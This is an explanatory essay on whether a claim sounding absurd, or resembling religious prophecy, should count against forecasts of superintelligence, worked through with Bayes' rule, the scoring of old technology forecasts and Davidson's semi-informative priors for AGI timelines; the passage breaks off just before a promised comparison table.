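# Whether implausibility or resemblance to religion should count against claims of superintelligence

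## What is claimed about superintelligence, and what are the two objections?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because its advantage is limited to chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as a machine that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, is a lower bar because it only has to match people. The idea of superintelligence goes back to the 1960s. *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (Nautilus, 2026) credits it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass humans in all intellectual activities and could itself design better machines. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the current term.

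Many objections to forecasts that such a machine is coming concern engineering or philosophy. Two others, that the forecast is too extraordinary to believe and that it resembles religious prophecy, do not address the forecasters' arguments. How much either should lower confidence in the forecast is a question about evidence, and answering it requires a little probability theory and some care about what the forecasters claim.

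The word "superintelligence" also needs care, because since September 2026 it has had an official American meaning very different from Bostrom's. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Wiley's client alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. An ordinary spam filter meets that definition. Nautilus reports that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg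 Casar had used the word more narrowly when they proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as one type of AI. The two objections concern only the narrow sense, because the official one includes ordinary software that nobody finds implausible.

### Four claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that superintelligence is possible. Both sides accept much of the case for it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a hostile critic, accepts in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) that thinking minds exist, that most people can accept that the brain is ordinary matter, and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. But he argues that nobody knows whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximised, because we can define it only by pointing to ourselves.

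A claim about superintelligence can include when it will arrive, and most of the disagreement can be about that date. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that AI safety circles treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled. A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence, but doubts that language models lead to it, then asked Newport whether he thought it was impossible, possible but more than twenty years away, or something that might or might not arrive within twenty years. The reader held the last view and thought it was reason enough to discuss the subject, since people plan pensions and infrastructure over the same span. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar distinction in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, where it held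 that one can think the dangers are worth studying now without thinking the machines are imminent.

Another claim is that superintelligence will arrive through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine ability as AI systems improve AI systems. Unlike the claim that superintelligence is possible, this one requires that machines can redesign themselves or their successors, and that each round of improvement makes the next easier or faster. MIRI holds a fairly exact version, in which the feedback loop has doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence has a part one can optimise repeatedly, and notes that no surgeon has become great by operating on his own talent for surgery. Even if he is right, superintelligence could arrive another way. Newport's reader thinks the brain's algorithms, once somebody works them out, would be enough if they ran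 on faster and larger hardware, without self-improvement.

The last claim is that superintelligence will bring catastrophe or paradise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted Newport's essay, compares humanity to ants on a building site, which the builders kill without meaning them any harm. Optimists expect an end to scarcity and even to death. Both expectations depend on what goals such a machine would have and how much power its intelligence would give it. Someone who agrees with Cegłowski that complex minds tend to have complex and perhaps lazy motives has a reason to doubt the catastrophe, but this is no reason to doubt that such a machine could be built.

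A conjunction of these claims can't be more probable than any one of them, because it is true only if every claim in it is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 95% chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50% chance that someone builds it by 2050 if it is possible, a 40% chance that it comes by an intelligence explosion if someone does, and a 50% chance that the result is catastrophe or paradise in that case. The whole story then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9.5%. If a critic shows that an explosion is half as likely as assumed, the probability of the whole story drops to under 5%, but the probability that someone builds a superintelligence by 2050 stays at 47.5%.

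Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic too. If they treat the 9.5% as the probability of catastrophe or paradise, they will underestimate it, because 9.5% is the probability of only one detailed story. Either outcome might also follow from a superintelligence that people built slowly. If the chance of one or the other, given a slow arrival, were 30%, the slow route would add about 8.5 points and bring the total to 18%.

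### The two objections

Newport gives the objection from implausibility. What astonished him in an interview with Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky never said how anyone would build "something as speculative and outlandish as superintelligent machines". Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the right fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would stop him and ask why he expected a Tyrannosaurus, and a general sense that genetics is moving fast would not satisfy them. There is a sound principle under the joke. A claim far outside all experience ought to come with more support than a claim that the bus will be late, and a listener who has heard only extrapolation may fairly decline to move. (Newport adds that the coding models of the time could manage little beyond basic demonstrations. That is a claim about the evidence, which the measured progress of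 AI can test, and the objection does not need it.)

Cegłowski puts the objection from religion more bluntly: "What it really is is a form of religion." Believers, he says, imagine a machine that is all-powerful and all-knowing, like God, and that will be either benevolent or the Devil. He says they also feel that they must act at once, need money, and hope to live for ever. The more serious form of the objection is that clever people can build persuasive arguments for false conclusions, especially conclusions that answer to old hopes and fears, so it makes sense to look also at what sort of belief this is and how similar beliefs have fared. MIRI, which argues the other side, concedes that humans have a long tradition of millenarianism, the belief that the world is about to be completely transformed, and that most millenarians have been wrong and have harmed themselves by acting on it.

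Critics inside the technology world have argued since the 2010s that claims of superintelligence are implausible and that they resemble religion. Newport makes both objections together when he writes of an "article of faith" and an "evangelical conviction". The term has also entered official use. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the leaders of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December company representatives and officials set dates for carrying out the accord.

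### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability that one gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. People often base priors on a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have proved true or events of a given kind have happened. The past cases used to calculate that rate are the reference class. If 30 of the last 1,000 parcels from a shop arrived broken, the base rate is 3%, which is a sensible prior for the next parcel being broken. Nobody disputes the reference class for parcels, but a forecast of superintelligence could be classed with prophecies of the end of the world or with engineers' predictions of new machines, and there is no reason to expect both classes to have the same base rate.

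Forecasters who use base rates are taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims, or claims made by similar people, have fared. The inside view means judging a claim by its own arguments and details. A family planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when it adds up the days for plumbing, tiling and cupboards, and the outside view when it asks how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The two views often disagree, and for kitchens the outside view is usually more accurate. Both objections to superintelligence are outside-view arguments, or close to it. MIRI distrusts such arguments because they apply equally to people whose unusual views are correct.

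The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports or counts against a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. MIRI illustrates the last case with a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Both are equally easy to mock, so a bystander learns nothing about the sum from seeing either one mocked successfully.

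The US government's change of vocabulary comes close to that case. Trump had argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the new term mandatory. The administration would have reason to improve the technology's image whether or not anyone was close to building a superintelligence. It also cited rapidly advancing capabilities, so the ratio is perhaps slightly above 1.

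Bayes' rule joins the prior to the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

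In words: **posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.** The posterior is simply the probability after counting the evidence.

A claim can still be probably false after evidence that is strong by most standards. If a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and the evidence is 20 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. A head count gives the same result. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence turns up for 40% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones, it turns up for 40 true claims and 198 false ones, and 40 out of 238 is about 17%.

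How much the starting point matters is plain when the evidence stays fixed and the prior changes:

| Prior | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 9 |
| 1% | 17% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 999 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 999,999 |

### Where each objection enters

Implausibility lowers the prior. Newport's complaint is that the forecasters' prior is too high, and if he is right, they need far more evidence than they have offered. But "outlandish" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and as the table shows, evidence that should convince someone with the first prior should barely move someone with the second. Until the critic gives at least a rough figure, nobody can tell what evidence would answer him. He also has to say which claim he finds outlandish. A world without death is a much stranger idea than a machine that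 out-thinks its makers, and its strangeness does not lower the prior for such a machine.

Some critics use the resemblance to religion as a base-rate argument. They say that forecasts of superintelligence belong with past announcements that the world was about to be transformed, that nearly all of those failed, and that the prior should therefore be low. This argument depends on whether those announcements are the right reference class.

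Others offer the resemblance to religion as evidence about the believers. Its weight then depends on how probable a fervent, urgent, quasi-religious following would be if superintelligence were coming, compared with how probable it would be if superintelligence were not. If those probabilities were, purely for illustration, 60% and 90%, the likelihood ratio would be two-thirds, and the 17% in the worked case would fall to about 12%. The drop is real but modest, because superintelligence would also be likely to attract fervent people if it were coming. A critic can lower the probability further by arguing that believers of this kind are poor witnesses. If the original ratio of 20 rested partly on their testimony, and discounting it brings the ratio down to 5, a 1% prior rises only to about 5%.

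A critic can use both arguments only if they draw on different facts. If the critic has already lowered the prior because forecasts like this one usually fail, then lowering the odds again because the believers resemble people whose forecasts usually fail counts the same track record twice.

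## How much should it count that a claim sounds absurd?

When Newport called superintelligent machines outlandish, he relied on the rule that the less a claim resembles what we are used to, the less likely it is to be true. Yudkowsky discussed this rule, the absurdity heuristic, in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). Everyone uses this mental shortcut daily, and it usually works. It lets us reject, without checking, a claim that an egg unscrambled itself or a stranger's report of meeting a little blue man in the street.

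Yudkowsky suggests that the shortcut mirrors another, the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a test of that habit by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They offered 125 students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked a sequence and would win $25 if it came up. They preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, with 65% choosing the longer sequence. It has more green, so it looks more typical of the die, but it can't come up unless the shorter one does, because the shorter one is its last five rolls.

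Added detail can fool professionals in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasting analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability. A step-by-step story of how a machine takes over the world may therefore sound less absurd than the bare claim that one will, even though the story is less probable.

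### When appearances mislead

Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which the heuristic misleads, one of which is when we know a law that overrides appearances. Most objects fall, so an object that rises looks absurd. But anyone who knows why things fall can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation completely. His historical example is the radio inventor Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. The charge, as Yudkowsky quotes it, was that de Forest had made "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years. AT&T engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915. Yudkowsky suspects that people react most strongly to absurdity when it might be a sign of cheating, as it might have been when de Forest asked investors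 for money.

People who know the laws can also be wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor. Rutherford based his judgment on experiments in which bombarding atoms used far more energy than it released, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. He was right about those experiments, but he assumed that no other method was possible. Similarly, Newport's complaint that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build a superintelligence is good evidence that nobody knows how to do it yet, but weaker evidence that nobody will find out.

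Statistics and other abstract evidence can also override appearances. Yudkowsky's example is the contentious finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. Even a reader who doubts the finding can see that "medicine cures" doesn't answer it, because that reply ignores the studies.

Finally, the heuristic relies on surface regularities that may not last as long as the forecast period. Yudkowsky thinks they usually don't last fifty years, so a true description of the world fifty years from now will generally sound absurd today. A commenter on the post replied that some surface features must last longer than others, and that we have too little research on which ones do to justify such a strong claim. That seems right. People will almost certainly still eat dinner and quarrel with their relatives in fifty years, and a forecast that they won't deserves the scepticism it gets,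 but what machines can do has been much less stable.

Physical laws still limit what can happen. Yudkowsky points out that many twentieth-century events would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century, but that none of them, as far as anyone knows, violated the conservation of energy, a law known in 1850. Another commenter thought this was slightly overstated, because nuclear reactions do violate the law as people understood it in 1850. Physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Someone in 1850 who ignored how absurd a claim sounded and trusted only the known laws would still have had grounds to rule out atomic power.

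No known law forbids superintelligence, as even Cegłowski accepts, but nobody can calculate its arrival the way they can calculate how fast a balloon rises. The case for it rests on abstract evidence and on the suspicion that "machines do not out-think people" is the kind of regularity that fails over fifty years. Both are reasons to give less weight to how strange the claim sounds, but they don't show that it is true.

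### Has crying "absurd" done worse than a coin flip?

Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy means complete uncertainty, which is a probability of 50% on a yes-or-no question. He means that people who dismissed absurd-sounding predictions would have scored better if they had given each one a 50% chance.

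The logarithmic score, a standard way of marking probability forecasts, shows what would have to be true for that to hold. After each question the forecaster pays a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that he gave to what actually happened. Saying 50% costs 0.69 whatever happens. Saying 1% costs only 0.01 if the claim proves false, but 4.61 if it proves true. If a share q of all "absurd" claims come true, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% pays on average:

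4.61q + 0.01(1 − q)

This exceeds 0.69 only when q is more than about 15%. The table gives the total penalty over 100 such claims; lower is better.

| Share that come true | Always says 1% | Always says 10% | Always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 12.7 | 69.3 |
| 10% | 47.0 | 32.5 | 69.3 |
| 15% | 69.9 | 43.5 | 69.3 |
| 30% | 138.9 | 76.5 | 69.3 |

One commenter worked through the case where 10% of absurd-sounding claims come true. A forecaster who gives every such claim a 1% chance does better than one who always says 50%, but much worse than one who says 10%. He gave each claim that came true a tenth of the probability that the 10% forecaster did, and that loss far outweighs his gains on the nine claims he was right to doubt. The more extreme his dismissals, the fewer claims need to come true before he does worse than the person who always says 50%. That threshold is about 10%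 if he takes "absurd" to mean one in a thousand, and about 5% if he takes it to mean one in a million.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true only if roughly one in seven of the things that people called absurd, at odds of about a hundred to one against, came true, and he gives no figure for this. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky was thinking of things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, which is "a highly self-selected sample". People remember ideas that were wrongly laughed at, such as radio, better than ideas that were rightly laughed at, such as perpetual-motion machines. This commenter expected the heuristic to do a fair bit better than 50% on all the predictions made in 1900.

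Memory can also distort the sample in the other direction. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave five groups of students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He told four of the groups how it had ended, naming a different outcome to each, and asked all five how probable each of the four outcomes had been. Each outcome got a substantially higher probability from the group that had been told it occurred than from the other groups. This is hindsight bias, and it makes past surprises look ordinary. Someone who grew up with radio may not think to list it among the absurd ideas that came true. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger, so remembered examples can't settle the question.

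### What became of old forecasts

A fairer test scores a whole batch of old forecasts, including the dull ones and the failures. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay as they were did not do significantly better or worse than predictions of change. This is some evidence against the absurdity heuristic, since predictions of no change sound the least absurd, though people rarely make them unless a change already looks possible. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That gives more reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe or paradise than to distrust the claim that someone will build a superintelligence.

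In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst. According to the abstract of Albright's paper, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made that field easier to predict. If so, the computing forecasts did well because they followed a measurable trend,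 and we can infer less from their success about forecasts that go beyond such a trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that many to come true. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, their total penalty on the logarithmic score would be about 131. A scoffer who gave each one 1% would have a penalty of 208. Both would have done better to treat every forecast as unknown and give it 50%, for a penalty of 69.

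None of these figures isolates the forecasts that sounded strange when people made them. The closest is in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked the research group Arb to mark the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and ignored their stories. Its scorers also estimated how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Karnofsky calls a prediction "difficult" if it was above trend, oddly detailed, or had no trend behind it at all. His figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

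| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Difficult and right | Difficult and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 14 | 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 25 | 37 |

Excluding the ambiguous ones, 44% of all the predictions were right, as were 40% of the difficult ones. Difficult predictions made up 15% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones, which gives a rough likelihood ratio for strangeness of about 0.86. That barely counts against a claim, but the ratio varied greatly between writers. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did slightly better than their others. Heinlein, who Karnofsky says "did a lot of predicting outlandish stuff about space travel", got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and his ratio is about one to seven. A reader in 1950 would have done well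 to discount Heinlein's wilder ideas and not Asimov's, but would have needed some way to know that in advance.

All these hit rates depend heavily on how the predictions are scored. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, and it agreed with Arb's scorers on only 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found. If near misses and ambiguous cases count as failures, Asimov's overall rate falls from 44% to 35%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did worse. Karnofsky reports that assessors judged 52% of his 1999 predictions for 2019 false, and that the false and weakly false ones together outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. In another list of 59 Kurzweil predictions, only 4 came true on a strict reading. At that rate, a skeptic who gave every prediction a 1% chance would easily outscore someone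 who gave each one 50%.

There are two further reasons not to rely on the 40%. The sample contains predictions that well-read authors thought worth publishing, so it leaves out cranks, whose predictions probably did much worse. Most of the difficult predictions were also modest compared with superintelligence. One of Asimov's best, from 1964, was that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

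Still, the figures fit a distinction that one of Yudkowsky's commenters drew between two meanings of "absurd". Calling a claim absurd can mean that it lacks surface plausibility or that it has almost no chance of being true. The commenter thought that a lack of surface plausibility must be some evidence against a claim, but that for a distant forecast it could never be enough by itself to show that the claim has almost no chance of being true. Even Heinlein's ratio, the lowest in the table, would only reduce an even chance to about 12%. Reducing it to one in a million would take a ratio of about one in a million, and nothing in the record of old forecasts suggests that strangeness is such strong evidence against a claim.

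### Every argument stops somewhere

Everyone sometimes has to rely on judgements of absurdity. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such judgements in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022). He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly on the grounds that the idea was absurd, and a reader complained. Alexander believes several things that many people find absurd, including that AI is dangerous, so he wondered whether he could fairly use that argument.

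He imagines having carefully calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The calculation assumes that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that by studying Saudi construction costs, but then he would be assuming that there is no Saudi conspiracy to develop and hide amazing building technology. His only reason for ruling out the conspiracy is that it would be absurd. He would be closed-minded if he questioned no assumptions, but any further argument would have assumptions of its own, so to reach a conclusion he has to stop at some point and trust his judgement.

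Both sides in the dispute about superintelligence eventually rely on a judgement that something is absurd. A forecaster who extrapolates the progress of computers will eventually have to say that it would be absurd for progress to stop just at the human level. A critic may find it equally absurd that a program trained to predict text could run the world. Neither can keep supporting the last step with further arguments forever, so ending in such a judgement is not a special weakness of either case. How much the judgement should count depends on whether it was made before or after considering the evidence that could have changed it.

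Alexander has a workable rule for public argument, which is to stop at the first level where the audience agrees. Hardly anyone thought Neom was a good idea, so he could point to it without explaining what was wrong with it. Newport's imaginary lecture about fences for a Tyrannosaurus also works because everybody in the hall already thinks the animal is absurd. The rule does not allow mockery where people disagree. As a young man, Alexander read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found sceptics who merely called the idea absurd and its believers morons. He agreed with their conclusion, but they did not help anyone who wanted to know what was wrong with the studies. Informed people disagree about superintelligence, so by this rule a critic who only calls it absurd has not yet said anything useful to those on the other side.

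Knowing what to do is harder for someone thinking alone. Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's three circumstances but finds them of limited use, because they cover the rare occasions when somebody has already presented clear facts that contradict a person's intuition. They do not help a person decide when to look for such facts. Alexander offers parts of what he calls "a mediocre answer". People can practise making predictions, and if things they gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing claims too early. They can look again when someone they trust asks them to. They can also occasionally check something that seems certain, in the hope that if everybody does this, somebody will catch the claims wrongly dismissed as absurd.

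Practice helps less with judging claims about superintelligence than with most subjects, because a fifty-year forecast gives no feedback for fifty years. Forecasts about next year's machines do give feedback. Critics who have repeatedly dismissed things that machines then did within a year or two have reason to trust their sense of the absurd less, as do believers whose predictions repeatedly fail to come true.

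Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim has come to one's attention. If he wondered for no reason whether a random number between one and a million would be 282,058, he could dismiss the idea at once. The Saudi government says it will build Neom, so that idea deserves a little more thought, and a doubter has to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on something impossible. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king whom people are afraid to contradict. He admits that this is close to Bulverism, the trick of explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false, and that he dislikes such arguments. Anyone who dismisses superintelligence as absurd must likewise explain why many AI researchers take it seriously, and the objection from religion is one attempt to do so.

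### "It sounds like science fiction"

People who find superintelligence absurd often say it sounds like science fiction. This would be evidence against the claim if false ideas got into stories more often than true ones that had seemed equally plausible beforehand, but there is no obvious reason why they should. Novelists choose ideas that make good stories, and dramatic ideas may well be less probable than dull ones. But a critic who has already lowered the prior because the claim is dramatic can't lower it again because novelists like drama.

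An appearance in fiction doesn't count in favour of a claim either. The lists of inventions foreseen by novelists, which people who defend bold forecasts like to cite, suffer from the same selection as lists of things that people once called absurd. Few science-fiction authors regard themselves as forecasters, and according to Big Issue, Asimov denied having any power to predict the future. His story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would reach the top of the mountain, appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. Arb's hit rates don't show how well fiction predicts, because they are based on what the three writers said outside their fiction.

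Resemblance to a particular film plot, however, can be a reason for doubt. A prediction that a machine will wake up, come to hate its makers and fight them with an army of robots should get a low probability because it combines many details that nobody has reason to expect together. The bare claim that machines will greatly exceed human abilities includes none of those details. A film can also make its plot seem more likely than it is, because people judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, and the film gives viewers an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic.

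Fiction does matter when it is the source of a forecaster's confidence. If a researcher expects superintelligence mainly because of novels they read at fifteen, that opinion adds little to the evidence, and a listener who had counted it as expert testimony should stop counting it. Any measurements and arguments the researcher offers should still get the weight they would get from anyone else.

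## What starting probability should the claim get?

A critic who calls superintelligence outlandish has not yet said how unlikely it is. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky suggested a way to estimate that probability. He thinks that when people call a claim "too wild" but can't fault its arguments, they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at things that makes the claim very unlikely. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the millions of startups that never came close. When someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener remembers that it has lasted for centuries. Each of these thoughts supplies a prior, and the speaker can then explain what makes this startup or this decade different.

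Karnofsky was defending his own forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Apart from AI's history of hype, the simple views that seem to count against this forecast are that people have tried to build such machines for decades and failed, that the economy grows slowly and steadily, and that our century is unlikely to be the decisive one. These views lead to very different priors, partly because the priors are for different claims.

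### Counting the years of failure

AI research began as a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and one of its central aims has always been to build a machine that can do whatever people can. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, who was Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asks what we should expect if we know little more than that nobody has succeeded yet. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and receives one short update a year, on how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

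He starts from the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about sunrises. Suppose you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had also watched two earlier days and seen the sun rise on one of them. With AI, every year so far has been a failure, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

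Taken literally, this is far too optimistic. It would have told the founders of the field that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first year, p. After n failures the chance of success in the next year becomes 1/(n + 1/p), which is Laplace's rule when p is 1/2, and the chance of another failure is (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + 1/p). To get the chance of failing for m more years, multiply m such fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, because the top of each fraction equals the bottom of the one before, and what remains is (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + m + 1/p − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives:

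**chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)**

From 1956 to 2021 there were 65 years of failure. For the following 15 years, Laplace's p of 1/2 gives 15/81, or 18.5%, while a p of 1/300 gives 15/379, or 4.0%. Other choices of p give these results:

| First-year probability | First 50 years, as seen from 1956 | 2021 to 2036 | 2021 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98% | 18.5% | 54% |
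| 1/50 | 51% | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.0% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |

Davidson chose p by looking at four kinds of precedent, all of which he warns are weak. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he reduced the estimate to about 1/300 a year. About one in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is solved each year, though he doubts that they have much in common with AGI. He also guessed that scientists are now trying to build about ten technologies as transformative as AGI. If each had more than a 1/100 chance per year, we would have to expect implausibly many revolutions every decade.

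Davidson used his remaining precedent to put a number on the common objection that AGI is unrealistic because it would change the world too much. He supposed that two changes on that scale had happened in all of history, allowed for today's faster technological progress, and concluded that p should be below 1/130. That is low for a single year, but not for a century. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

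The failures matter little. If p is 1/300, then 65 years without success reduce the chance for the next year only to 1/365, since someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. A critic who wants a much lower prior must start with a lower p. To bring the chance of AGI by 2036 down to 1%, p must be about 1/1,400, which means thinking in 1956 that the researchers had only an even chance of success within 1,400 years. For a chance of one in a million, the critic would have needed to expect about 15 million years of work.

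People were trying to save themselves labour long before 1956, so the count could start earlier. Starting it in 5000 BC lowers Davidson's 4% chance of AGI by 2036 only to about 3% if each year is weighted by population, economic growth or technological progress. Weighted this way, the millennia before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years. Treating all years alike lowers the chance to about 0.2%, but a year in ancient Egypt brought much less technological progress than a year now.

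A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method by the research group Epoch AI, made a more basic complaint. The reader thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, or to connect its chance of success with that of later trials, and called the method useless. Davidson agrees that it is unrealistic to treat research as a series of independent lottery draws, but he thinks the results depend little on that assumption. When he assumed instead that researchers must complete several steps in order, the chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler estimate. One can also ignore the draws and read a p of 1/300 as a guess that AGI has an even chance of taking more than 299 years. This is a guess about how hard the problem is, which the critic also has to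 make.

### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years measure effort poorly, because many more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI as one attempt. He set the odds so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same estimate as it did when he counted calendar years. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, so each year contained more attempts, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

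Davidson also counted attempts by computation, treating each 1% increase in the amount used to develop the largest AI system as one attempt. Between 1956 and 2020 this amount grew by nearly 18 factors of ten. Cheaper computing accounted for 11 of these, and almost seven came from the largest budget rising from a notional dollar to the roughly $4.6 million that OpenAI spent on its language model GPT-3. Davidson expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest system then cost $100 million, a cautious assumption, the total would grow by 3.3 more factors of ten. If it cost $100 billion, a bold assumption, the total would grow by 6.3. Even someone who had started out very optimistic would get a chance of at most 3.3/21, or 16%, in the first case and 6.3/24, or 26%, in the second. Davidson's central figure for this method was 15%, partly because he gave half the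 weight to starting the count around the time computers came to rival the brain.

His overall estimates combine all three measures and start with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. They are 8% by 2036, about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The table compares them with Karnofsky's forecast and shows the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to have to move from his estimates to Karnofsky's.

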